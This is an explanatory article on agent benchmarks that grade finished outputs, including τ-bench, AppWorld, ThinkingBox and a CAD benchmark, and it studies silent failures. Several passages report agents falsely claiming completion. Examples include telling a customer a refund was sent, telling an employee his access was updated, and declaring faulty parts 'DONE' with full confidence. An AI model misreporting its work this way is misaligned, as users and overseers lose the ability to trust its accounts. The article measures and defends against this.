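# Agent benchmarks that grade the finished output, and the silent failures their checks catch or hide

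## How agent benchmarks judge a finished task, and what a silent failure is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a service's programming interface (API). The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies its prompts and tools, handles retries and controls when the model stops. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a starting environment and a way of scoring the result. A run is one complete attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the record of its messages, tool calls and tool results.

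Many agent benchmarks examine what an agent leaves behind, such as a file, a patch to a program or a record in a database, and ignore how the agent worked. They do this because a request to repair a bug or cancel a flight has no answer key like those used in older AI tests and multiple-choice exams. The grader is the program, other model or person that decides whether the result is good enough.

### Why benchmarks grade the outcome

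Most tasks can be done well in more than one way. An agent cancelling an order may look the customer up by email or by order number, and may make a wrong tool call and then correct it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, advises test designers against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

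Checking the result is more reliable than trusting the agent's own account. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent's claim often doesn't match the outcome. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) reviewed 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark and, based on the wording of the closing message, classed 616 of them as claiming an action that had not happened.

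### The output contract

An output contract is the full set of conditions that the files, records or answer left by a run must meet for the task to count as done. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, write it down formally for files. Their benchmark adapts 233 tasks from 22 earlier ones and runs them all in one harness. Each task has an instruction, a starting workspace, a set of tools, a scorer, a time limit and a contract, and the contract is a list of pairs:

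$$C = \{(a_1, \varphi_1), \ldots, (a_n, \varphi_n)\}$$

Here $a_j$ is the path of a required file and $\varphi_j$ is a validity test, a function that takes the contents of the file and returns 1 or 0. If $W^*$ is the workspace at the end of the run and $W^*[a_j]$ is whatever sits at path $a_j$, then

$$\mathrm{Sat}(W^*, C) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[W^*[a_j] \text{ exists}\big] \cdot \varphi_j\big(W^*[a_j]\big)$$

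The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a single zero makes the product zero. Suppose a task calls for a table of monthly sales and a chart. A run that produces a perfect table but no chart scores 1 · 1 for the table and 0 for the chart, so its overall score is 0.

The formula is only as strict as its validity tests. If the only test for the sales table is that the file has twelve rows, a file with twelve rows of invented numbers passes. The formula also works for databases if a query replaces the path, but the contract must then also specify what should stay unchanged, because an agent can add the right record and damage ten others.

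Benchmark designers also choose whether to score a task as all or nothing. Liu and colleagues keep the task's score, a number between 0 and 1, separate from contract satisfaction. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps a developer see what to fix, but the customer in this example still has no refund.

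### Four common graders

Coding benchmarks mostly use hidden tests, which are programs that run the agent's code and that the agent does not see. SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real problem reports from popular Python projects, accepts a patch only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. Hidden tests take few resources to run and are repeatable, but they cannot detect a fault that none of them triggers.

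A final-state check suits tasks that change records. After the run, a program compares the database, files or application with what the task required. Benchmark builders have to decide in advance how many end states count as correct and how much of the other data to check for damage. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give builders a checklist that calls for the goal to include every state a successful run could reach, and for the check to cover irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones.

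A file or value check compares one file or one answer with an expected value. Exact comparison rejects answers with harmless differences. Anthropic describes a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected value was "96.124991…". A looser comparison, which searches for the expected words anywhere in the answer, can accept wrong answers. Unless the designer guards against it, an answer will pass if it puts "not" in front of the right word or lists every possibility.

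For reports, summaries and other open-ended work, benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the result against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Judges tend to give credit for plausible text. Liu and colleagues used fixed rules to flag suspicious scores from their judge, then sent these scores, the full trajectory and the final files to a second model from a different family. The second model removed 143 positive scores for lack of evidence, 86 of them for runs that had got stuck in a loop. It received only the flagged scores, so the judge may have made more such errors.

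### τ-bench, τ²-bench and AppWorld

τ-bench, which the customer-service AI company Sierra released in June 2024, puts the agent behind the help desk of an online shop or an airline. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) counts 165 tasks. In each, a second language model plays a customer with a scripted wish, while the agent has a written policy and tools that read and change the company's database. At the end the grader compares the database with an annotated goal, and where the task requires it, also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed to hear. Some requests are impossible under the policy, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and then the right final database is an untouched one. The current version of the family, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, adds voice calls and a banking domain with 698 internal documents, and repairs faulty tasks in the older domains. Success in the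 banking domain again depends on the database and not on how convincing the conversation sounds.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept the shop (115 tasks) and the airline (50) and added telephone support, where the customer can act too. The simulated customer holds a mock phone with 30 tools, one of which switches airplane mode on and off, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. A generator assembles these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that cure it and functions that test whether the cure worked. The combinations yield 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. In telephone support only the test functions count, applied to the final state: if the phone has service again, any route to that point passes. A goal that someone annotated by hand can be less forgiving. Anthropic recounts that Claude Opus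 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a τ²-bench flight-booking task and got the customer a better result than the expected one, which the benchmark scored as a failure. (Whether an airline would have been equally pleased is another matter.)

In AppWorld, the agent writes and runs code against nine simulated everyday apps, including versions of Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with 457 API functions between them. It has no customer to talk to. *ProST* (2025) reports 750 tasks from 250 scenarios. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must send Venmo payment requests to the coworkers who have not paid their share of a work dinner. The benchmark's reference solution, a known correct way to do the task, sends three requests. Unit tests then compare the database before and after the run, checking for both expected and unexpected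 changes. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) notes that this allows for several valid solutions. Abrich found unrequested changes that these tests miss. The agent also ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field, so its claim can be compared with the test results without interpreting its prose.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

Execution success means that the run, or the program it produced, ended without an error. The harness or the operating system reports it, but it doesn't show whether the task was done. Valid format means that the output opens; for example, the spreadsheet loads or the data file parses. A completion claim is the agent's own statement that it has finished. The verdict is the grader's pass or fail.

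A run's grade is separate from whether it did the task, so someone who doubts the grader has to check the task another way. Abrich, for instance, read AppWorld's own counters of database changes before the tests ran and compared them with the counters from a correct run.

A silent failure is a run that does not meet the task's requirements but ends without an error signal. If the agent also claims to have completed the task, the run is a false success.

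In a constructed example, a customer paid $38 for a kettle that arrived broken. The agent has to refund the $38 for order 5021 to her card and save a receipt file with the order number, amount and destination. The contract requires one new refund record with those values, no other change to the database, and a receipt that parses and matches the record.

A loud failure is one that nobody mistakes for a success. For example, if the payment service refuses the agent's login, the agent's script crashes and the harness logs the error.

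Now suppose the service accepts the request but marks it "awaiting confirmation", and releasing the money takes a second call that the agent never makes. The agent writes a receipt and tells the customer that her money is on its way. A final-state check finds no refund record and fails the run, so the benchmark catches the silent failure. If the grader had checked only the receipt, it would have given the run a false pass, which means accepting a run that did not do the task correctly.

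A grader can also reject a correct result, which is a false fail. For example, the agent may issue the correct refund but write the amount as "38", and the grader rejects the run because it compares the amount as text with "38.00". The grading program may also crash before it finishes, leaving the run ungraded even if the refund was correct. The people who run the benchmark can then grade the run again, drop it or enter a zero, but a zero records an unknown result as a failure. Abrich labeled runs with failed delivery or missing evidence "unresolved" and counted them as neither passes nor rejections.

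| Run | Ended without error | Receipt valid | Agent claims completion | Verdict | Refund correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud failure | no | no file | no | fail | no |
| Silent failure, caught | yes | yes | yes | fail | no |
| False pass | yes | yes | yes | pass | no |
| False fail | yes | yes | yes | fail | yes |
| Ungraded run | yes | yes | yes | none | yes |

All the runs except the loud failure have the same entries in the first three columns. A company that checks its agents only for crashes, unreadable files and apologetic messages could not tell these runs apart.

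An agent can also stop and write that it could not issue the refund. The software still records no error, but the customer knows she has not been refunded. Advani calls this an honest failure and distinguishes it from false success.

### The other meaning of "silent failure"

Some writers use "silent failure" for a correct result that an agent reached by a bad process. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model must work out the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. The model subtracts wrongly and gets $10, invents a "$5 adjustment", and answers $15, which is correct. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (Wu, Gao and Yang, 2026) applies the term to search agents whose answer may be right although the pages they cite do not support it. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) applies it to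 runs that extract the right data through a defective procedure.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success", which is a less ambiguous name. They had GPT-5 check τ-bench runs by three models for breaches such as misstating the company's policy or ignoring the customer's stated preferences, and found breaches in 27–78% of the runs the benchmark had passed. Such faults matter in practice because a bank, for example, would not keep an agent that skips the identity check, even if it happens to refund the right person.

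Failures in how an agent carries out a task are also harder to count than wrong answers. Wu and colleagues had judges from two model families label the same 100 runs and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 on whether the answer was correct, but only 0.03 on whether the agent had neglected the image it was supposed to use. Here, "silent failure" refers only to outcomes, and means that no error appears but the result does not meet the task's requirements. A rule about procedure can still be part of an output contract if following it leaves a trace the grader can look up, such as a logged identity check.

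### When a pass means what it should

Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on a study of 17 widely used benchmarks. Besides items on reporting, the checklist covers two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the run succeeded. They assessed ten benchmarks in detail and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and flaws in task validity in seven.

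False passes and false fails violate outcome validity. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a plain-language companion to the checklist, describes an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent had to find how long a route takes and answered "45 + 8 minutes". The grader accepted this, although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

A task can be invalid even when the grader compares everything correctly. Some τ-bench requests are impossible and require no change to the database, so an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, even if it can't apply the ticket rules. Invalid tasks can also fail capable agents. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that found tasks that require a script but don't specify where to save it, even though the tests check only one path.

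Anthropic's remedy is to write a reference solution for every task and confirm that it passes all the graders. This proves that the task is solvable but doesn't prevent false passes, since a grader that accepts everything also accepts the reference solution. If a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic also treats the task as probably broken.

### One run or many: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

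The same agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so benchmarks often run each task several times. The measure pass@1 is the chance that one run passes. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k the chance that all k do. If an agent passes a given task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

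and the benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. With p = 0.75 and three runs, pass^3 is about 42%.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ in how consistently they pass each task. Suppose agent A always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance of passing any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Over three runs, A's pass@3 (at least one success) and pass^3 (three successes) are also 50%, whereas B's are 87.5% and 12.5%. If someone reviews the attempts and keeps one that works, B is the better choice. If customers get one attempt each, the two agents fail equally often, but A always fails the same tasks, so its owner can identify them and send them to a person.

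Real agents lie somewhere between A and B. In Cao and colleagues' runs on the τ-bench shop, GPT-5 had a success rate of 79%, a pass@4 of 92% and a pass^4 of 58%. If it had had the same 79% chance on every task, pass@4 would have been 99.8% and pass^4 only 39%. So GPT-5 almost always passed some tasks and almost always failed others. On Sierra's harder banking tasks, the best model at their release in March 2026, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% on the first try and 9.3% in all four tries, according to Sierra. Leading models at the time routinely exceeded 80% pass^1 (the same as pass@1) in the older domains.

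All of these figures count pass or fail verdicts, and an agent can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct solution. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared the failed patches that coding agents produced in five runs at the same task and found them nearly identical, because the agent misread the problem in the same way each time. If the hidden tests miss that error, the agent gets a perfect pass^5 without ever solving the task.

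## ThinkingBox: office tasks judged by the records they leave

ThinkingBox is a benchmark of routine office work that Microsoft released in August 2026. Its grader compares the records an agent leaves with those a correct run would leave. Each agent attempts each task 20 times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, and its November revision reports results for 18 models. The 507 tasks belong to five invented companies: an online shop (98 tasks), a hotel group (104), a car insurer (100), an online bank's internal IT desk (104) and a consulting firm's IT and personnel support (101). Tasks include refunding an order, adding a driver to an insurance policy and giving an employee access to a system. Each company's written rules set out who is entitled to what.

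### The five parts of a task

Li and colleagues write a task as a list of five things:

$$x = (b_0, g, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C})$$

The initial backend state $b_0$ is everything in the company's databases when the run begins, including old tickets, earlier payments and approvals relevant to the request. The goal $g$ is the opening request plus the facts the customer or employee can supply if the agent asks. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools for reading and changing records, and $\mathcal{U}$ is a language model that plays the person making the request. Neither the agent nor this simulated user can see the checks $\mathcal{C}$.

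When the conversation ends, the software extracts the side effects, meaning the lasting changes to the records:

$$e = \Delta_x(s_0, s_T, \rho)$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the states before and after the run, and $\rho$ is the trajectory. Each check $c_i$ returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

$$V(x, \rho) = \prod_i c_i(s_T, e, \rho)$$

As in OmniStepBench's contracts for files, one failed check fails the run.

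The main check compares the hash of the final database with the hash of a "golden" database that holds the correct result. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows the test for a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. In the golden database, the booking includes the request and the support ticket is solved. If the hashes differ, the test runner lists the fields that differ. A duplicate ticket or a change to another guest's booking fails the run, as a missing request does. Graders in some other benchmarks miss such extra changes.

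In 30 tasks, an LLM judge also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message. For the quiet room, the question is whether the agent said that the preference depends on availability. In the other 477 tasks, nothing checks the message, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly to the customer still passes. Li and colleagues accept this because using a judge on every task would make the verdicts less repeatable.

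### A payment extension, from request to verdict

Li and colleagues print one failure in full. A car-insurance customer, Maria Rodriguez, is seven days late with a $210 payment and asks for an extension. The initial state shows that her policy is in its grace period, that she has "Preferred" status, and that she has had two payment arrangements in the past 12 months. The insurer allows a Preferred customer no more than two, so the correct outcome is a refusal.

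The agent starts well. It finds the customer by email address, opens her policy, profile and billing account, and asks for her date of birth to confirm her identity, which the simulated customer gives. It then looks up her arrangement history, finds two prior arrangements, and mentions them in the description of a new support ticket. It grants the extension anyway, moves the due date to October 15, marks the ticket as solved and tells the customer that her account now shows three arrangements.

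Every tool call succeeded, the customer has no reason to complain, and the closing message describes the changes accurately. The run still fails, because the comparison with the golden database finds a third arrangement that should not exist. To catch the error, an LLM judge reading the same conversation would have had to know the limit and apply it, which the agent had just failed to do.

### How the builders checked the tasks

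Final records are useful evidence only if they come from a single run. Before each attempt, the software starts fresh copies of the tool servers, loads the same initial records and opens a separate session. Afterwards it collects the side effects and shuts the servers down, even if the run crashed. The agent cannot access the commands that do this.

Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, along with tasks that had broken tools, inconsistent records or ambiguous goals. In Microsoft's quiet room example, a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order would reject an agent that opens the support ticket first, skips a redundant lookup or repeats a read after a brief error.

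τ-bench lacks this last protection, so empty responses pass some of its impossible requests. In ThinkingBox a refusal can leave a record too. In one insurance task the customer cannot prove her identity, so the agent must not send her an ID card, and the agent that passed left a pending support ticket explaining why.

ThinkingBox keeps only tasks with a single correct end state, which removes the need to list alternatives. This makes grading simple, but it excludes a good deal of office work, since two competent clerks may settle the same complaint differently.

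The published accounts of the quiet-room task don't quite agree. Microsoft's test requires the booking to contain the words "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", and the agent has to ask for that detail. Li and colleagues print a run on the same booking in which GPT-5.4 entered only "quiet room", never asked for more, and passed. Microsoft may have changed the example for its article. If it didn't, the comparison ignores the wording of that field, and an agent can pass with a booking that could put the guest next to an ice machine.

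To test the harness itself, Li and colleagues ran HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python programming problems, inside ThinkingBox. The published scores for four older OpenAI models all fell within the 95% intervals of the new runs. They also found that the harness had caused GPT-3.5-Turbo to fail two problems, on which the model called a built-in reporting tool instead of returning its code.

### The simulated user

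One model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays every customer and employee. It receives the conversation but none of the tool calls, so it can't help an agent that mishandles a tool error. It is instructed to copy names, numbers and dates exactly, to say "I don't know" when it has no answer, and to volunteer nothing. It replies at most ten times. If the agent's last message seems to settle the matter, it is told to reply "Thanks, that solves it", so that reply is weak evidence that the agent did the job.

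Li and colleagues ran an automatic audit of 19,390 messages from the simulated user and flagged 6.33% as ungrounded, meaning that they contained something the user had no basis for. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they sampled, so the figure is probably too high. The rate also varied widely by agent, from 0.39% of the messages sent to Qwen3.6-27B to 23.88% of those sent to GPT-5.2. Nobody has validated these separate rates by hand. If they are roughly right, some agents faced a less reliable customer than others, and some of GPT-5.2's failures may have started with something the customer made up.

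The audit looked only for unsupported statements, but a simulator can be faulty in other ways. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as a changed goal or a readiness to approve broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected only five or six of the ten, and all three missed a simulated user that favored one agent over the others.

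ThinkingBox's simulated user is also easier to deal with than many people, because it never misremembers a fact, changes its mind or loses patience. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike than the people, and the agent succeeded more often with them. The simulators also tended to give all their information at once, which ThinkingBox's instructions forbid. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reports that agents succeed substantially less often on τ-bench when the simulated user is deliberately difficult.

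Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Li and colleagues used one simulator throughout, so the size of this effect on ThinkingBox is unknown. ThinkingBox scores probably somewhat overstate how well agents would do at a company with ordinary, forgetful customers.

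### What 20 attempts reveal

Each model made 10,140 runs, 20 on each task. The weakest, MiniMax-M2.5, passed 19 of those runs. The table shows results for five of the stronger models. Its last three columns count the tasks that each model passed in all 20 runs, in some but not all, and in none.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | All 20 | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
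| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5's pass@1 of 66.50% means that about one run in three fails. Its pass^20 of 47.53% means that it passed all 20 runs on just under half of the tasks, and a company might consider leaving that kind of work to the agent. It failed every run on 106 tasks, which people can take over. The remaining 160 tasks are the hardest to manage. Opus 5 passed them in 12 of 20 runs on average, so one success is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

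Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, solving all but 31 tasks at least once. Opus 5 never solved 106 tasks, so Kimi-K3 must have solved at least 75 of those, which shows that most of them are possible. But Kimi-K3 solved only 68 tasks every time. The gap is wider for Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, passed about half of its runs, and solved 38 tasks every time.

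Retrying until one attempt works is harmless in ThinkingBox because it restores the database each time. In real use, if an insurer's agent grants a forbidden extension, the customer has already been told about it by the time the agent retries.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one point in pass@1, but Astra passed all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks. Passing all 20 runs still doesn't guarantee that an agent will pass the task every time, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing each run will pass 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

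The counts in the table are a safer basis for comparison than the pass^20 percentages. Li and colleagues say that they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power and average the results, so a task with 19 passes in 20 contributes 0.36 instead of 0. Kimi-K3's 17.60% is therefore higher than the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs, which is 68 out of 507, or 13.4%. Opus 5's 47.53%, however, is exactly the share it passed in all 20 runs. Under the stated formula, this could happen only if it passed none of the 160 tasks with mixed results more than about 15 times, which is hard to believe when it passed them 12 times on average. Li and colleagues probably counted only tasks passed in all 20 runs for Opus 5, so the published percentages understate its lead over Kimi-K3.

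The scores also depend on how ungraded runs are counted. In August, Li and colleagues excluded 636 of o3-pro's runs because of system errors and reported a pass@1 of 20.60%. In November they counted such runs as failures, which lowered the figure to 19.31%. Both percentages are based on the same 1,958 passes.

Reliability also changes which model is the better buy. Li and colleagues estimate that a successful run costs $0.291 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.127 with GPT-5.6-sol, the cheapest by this measure. Dividing the cost of all 10,140 runs by the number of tasks passed every time instead gives $7.45 per task for Astra and $9.76 for GPT-5.6-sol. These estimates leave out the cost of repairing damage from failed runs, which for an insurer could easily be the largest item.

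These percentages don't predict how often an agent would fail at a particular company. The builders reconstructed the tasks from confidential support cases, with invented people and records, and do not claim that the mix is typical of office work. Results also differ by domain. Opus 5 fails 19.3% of its runs at the shop and 50.0% at the hotel group, where GPT-5.4 fails 31.9%.

### How many failures looked finished

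Li and colleagues write in their abstract that "many" failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions. According to an appendix, 79,853 of 121,680 runs across 12 models failed, and 84.86% of those failed runs ended cleanly, meaning that the last message contained the completion marker and no question. In 80.88% of failed runs, the agent had also called at least one tool that changes records, and in 67.24%, or 53,697 runs, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

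If a company accepted every run with all three signs, at least 56% of the accepted runs would be failures, even if all 41,827 passing runs showed them. The share would be lower for the best models, since the 12 models include some very weak ones.

These counts can include runs that were not false successes. The harness instructions require agents to write the completion marker whenever they finish, so an agent that honestly refuses a request also ends cleanly. The call that changes records may only have opened a support ticket. Still, a company that monitors its agents without looking at the records sees roughly these three signs.

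The database comparison found a wrong value in 77.61% of the failed runs, an unwanted extra change in 43.30% and a missing record or effect in 25.36%. Many runs had more than one of these faults.

### What the failure labels mean

Li and colleagues also used fixed rules to give each failed run one of four labels. On average across the models, 79.9% of failures were labelled tool usage, 10.3% wrong state update, 7.0% incomplete user resolution and 2.9% no state-changing action. Microsoft reports slightly different averages for the smaller August set of models, including 77.5% for tool usage.

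The order of the rules strongly affects these shares. A run counts as tool usage if the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or a lookup that found nothing. Only the remaining runs can get another label, first for a missing action, then for an incomplete reply and last for a wrong update. A run with a wrong refund and a tool error that the agent did not recover from therefore counts as tool usage.

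Tool-usage failures can also be false successes. In one, a bank employee with read-only access to an administration panel asks for permission to make changes. The tool rejects the new permission because he already has access. The agent should revoke the old permission before granting the new one, but instead it tells him that it has updated his access.

The payment extension counts as a wrong state update because every tool worked but the agent made a change that the rules forbid. Such updates make up 29.9% of all failures in car insurance and 3.5% in hotel booking, so an error log would miss a larger share of the failures in the insurance tasks than in the hotel tasks.

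Li and colleagues describe the labels as observable signs and do not present them as causes. In one shop run, for example, a customer complains that a $745 kitchen mixer has been stuck with the carrier for two weeks past its delivery date. The agent opens a ticket, marks it as solved although the parcel is still missing, and breaks off with the fragment "In the meantime?" The run is labeled "incomplete user resolution", but the grader does not read final messages in any of the shop tasks. The run failed because the ticket should have stayed on hold. A developer who relied on the label would work on the agent's closing message, and the run would still fail.

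## Mechanical parts and network files: outputs that open without error but miss the specification

ThinkingBox can check for an exact database match because it keeps only tasks with a single correct end state, but most files have many correct versions. Two engineers who model the same part in computer-aided design (CAD) software will write different code and save different files, and both parts may be right, so a grader has to measure the part itself. *CAD-bench*, a benchmark of 17 tasks from basic solids to gear trains, reports that a part can compile, render and resemble the requested object but still fail its mechanical requirements.

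Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, counted how often agents declare such parts finished.

### How a sentence becomes a check

The agents receive a written specification and write Python code for build123d, an open-source CAD library. A geometry kernel, the software that computes solid shapes, builds the part and measures its outer dimensions, volume and center of mass. It also measures the radius, position and length of every cylindrical surface, including the walls of holes. Five of the 13 tasks involve simple parts, such as a washer or a flange; six involve parts with several features, such as a stepped shaft; and two require the agent to change existing code.

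Every requirement in a specification corresponds to at least one of 122 checks. Of these, 58 compare a dimension with a target, 22 count cylinders and test how far they extend, and three test a ring of bolt holes. The other 39 test whether the solid is valid, whether a count is exact, or whether a value lies in a range. Most checks accept any value within a tolerance band around the target. The checks are meant to show whether the agent modeled the right part, so the bands are much wider than the few hundredths of a millimeter that a tight fit requires.

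In a constructed example, the specification asks for a flange 120 mm in diameter and 12 mm thick, with a 40 mm bore through the center and six 9 mm bolt holes through the plate, evenly spaced on a 90 mm pitch circle. (The pitch circle is the imaginary circle on which the centers of the holes lie.)

| Requirement | What the kernel measures | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| 120 mm in diameter | width and depth of the part | 119.5–120.5 mm |
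| 12 mm thick | height of the part | 11.8–12.2 mm |
| 40 mm bore through the center | radius and length of the central cylinder | radius 19.9–20.1 mm, length 11.8–12.2 mm |
| six 9 mm holes through the plate | number, radius and length of the outer cylinders | six, radius 4.4–4.6 mm, length 11.8–12.2 mm |
| evenly spaced on a 90 mm pitch circle | distance of each hole from the center, and the angle between holes | 44.8–45.2 mm, 59–61° |
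| one solid part | validity, number of solids, volume | valid, one, 116,057 mm³ ± 8% |

If the agent puts the holes on an 80 mm circle, each hole is 5 mm too close to the center, and the bolts of the matching part won't go through. The outer size, the bore, the number of holes and the volume are still correct, so only the pitch-circle check fails. Earlier research on CAD agents often scored how closely a part resembled a reference. This flange would score well that way, because the volume it shares with the correct one is about 95% of the volume the two occupy together.

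If the holes are right but the bore stops halfway through the plate, the extra metal adds 6.5% to the volume, which is within the 8% band. The bore's radius is also correct, so only the check on its length fails.

DeepSeek-V3.2 made a worse flange in an early round of the study. It failed both the bore and bolt-circle checks, and the agent delivered it with "DONE, confidence 1.0".

Rodrigues and colleagues define the silent-failure rate as a share of all attempts:

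$$\text{silent-failure rate} = \Pr[v \wedge d \wedge \neg\,\text{pass}]$$

Here $v$ means the kernel produced a valid solid, $d$ means the agent claimed completion, and $\neg\,\text{pass}$ means at least one check failed. Because the definition requires a claim of completion, the rate includes only false successes.

### Claims before and after measurement

Four models attempted each task three times, for 156 attempts per condition. In the first condition, the model writes its code once and never sees a measurement. In the second, the harness runs each version of the code and returns the kernel's measurements, without the targets or any verdict. The agent can then revise its code. If the agent writes DONE in the same message as new code, the harness rejects it and returns the measurements of that code first. The third condition splits the work among a planner, a coder and a checker, with the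 same model in all three roles, and the checker sees the same kind of measurements.

The table gives the share of correct parts and, in brackets, the number of silent failures in 39 attempts.

| Model | Single attempt | Measured before claim | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% (8) | 62% (1) | 41% (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% (4) | 100% (0) | 95% (1) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% (7) | 54% (2) | 38% (0) |
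| Qwen3.7-Max | 85% (3) | 95% (2) | 72% (3) |
| All four | 64.1% (22) | 77.6% (5) | 61.5% (4) |

Silent failures fell from 14.1% of single attempts to 3.2% of attempts under the claim rule. Claim precision, the share of completion claims that are true, rose from 64% to 96%.

The rise in claim precision exaggerates the progress on silent failures. In single attempts, the agents claimed completion 153 times and were wrong 55 times. In 33 of those 55 cases, the code had not produced a valid solid, which any harness that runs the code would catch. Among claims where the code did produce a valid solid, the share that were wrong fell from 18.3% to 4.0%, which is still a large improvement.

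The team with a checker had about as few silent failures, but it claimed completion only 89 times, against 126 under the claim rule. It never produced a valid solid in 53 of its 60 failed attempts, and it held back 11 correct parts. The prompts and feedback in the second condition, where the measurements were visible, used about 13 times as many tokens as those in single attempts.

The agents' stated confidence would not have let an engineer identify the bad parts. It averaged 0.97 in single attempts and 0.93 for silent failures across all conditions. After Haiku had seen measurements, its confidence separated correct from incorrect parts almost perfectly. Qwen3.7-Max stated 1.0 whatever the outcome.

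The data did not support Rodrigues and colleagues' prediction that silent failures would decline much less than crashes as models became more capable. Of the valid parts claimed in single attempts, 31% of Haiku's and 37% of DeepSeek's were wrong, compared with 10% of Sonnet's and 8% of Qwen's. Most of the runs date from June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so current agents may do better on parts this simple.

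### How much the claim rule contributed

Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the second condition with one change, to separate the effect of the rule from that of the feedback. The harness still returned the same measurements, but it accepted a claim submitted with new code, so an agent could finish before seeing the measurements for that code. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and claim precision dropped from 96.0% to 67.6%. The share of correct parts fell to 64.1%, the same as in single attempts, so measurements that an agent could skip apparently did not help it build more correct parts.

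Rodrigues and colleagues therefore credit the claim rule, not the feedback. The rule works by making the agent look at the feedback, so it would be of little use without any. The difference in silent failures is less certain than the difference in precision. If the rule had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one in 18 comparisons (p = 0.056), and Qwen had more silent failures with the rule (two) than without it (none). The Sonnet and Qwen runs under the old rule also took place three months after the runs they are compared with. The change in precision is far too large to be chance, although it probably again includes many claims about code that produced no valid solid.

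The rule does not help when an agent reads the measurements but doesn't act on them. In one of the five remaining silent failures, DeepSeek-V3.2 built a flanged bushing with a bore 15 mm long instead of the required 30 mm. The harness reported the length, and the agent noted the shortfall in its final reply, but then declared the part done with a confidence of 0.60.

### Auditing the grader

The first version of the grader was too lenient. Among other things, it did not check hole depth, so it passed an 8 mm plate in which Haiku had drilled four holes only 5 mm deep. Rodrigues and colleagues added checks for depth, for the position of each bolt hole and for features on the wrong face, then regraded 519 stored attempts, some of them from outside the main comparison. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail. The old grader had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection. No verdict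 changed from fail to pass, as expected when a grader only gains conditions.

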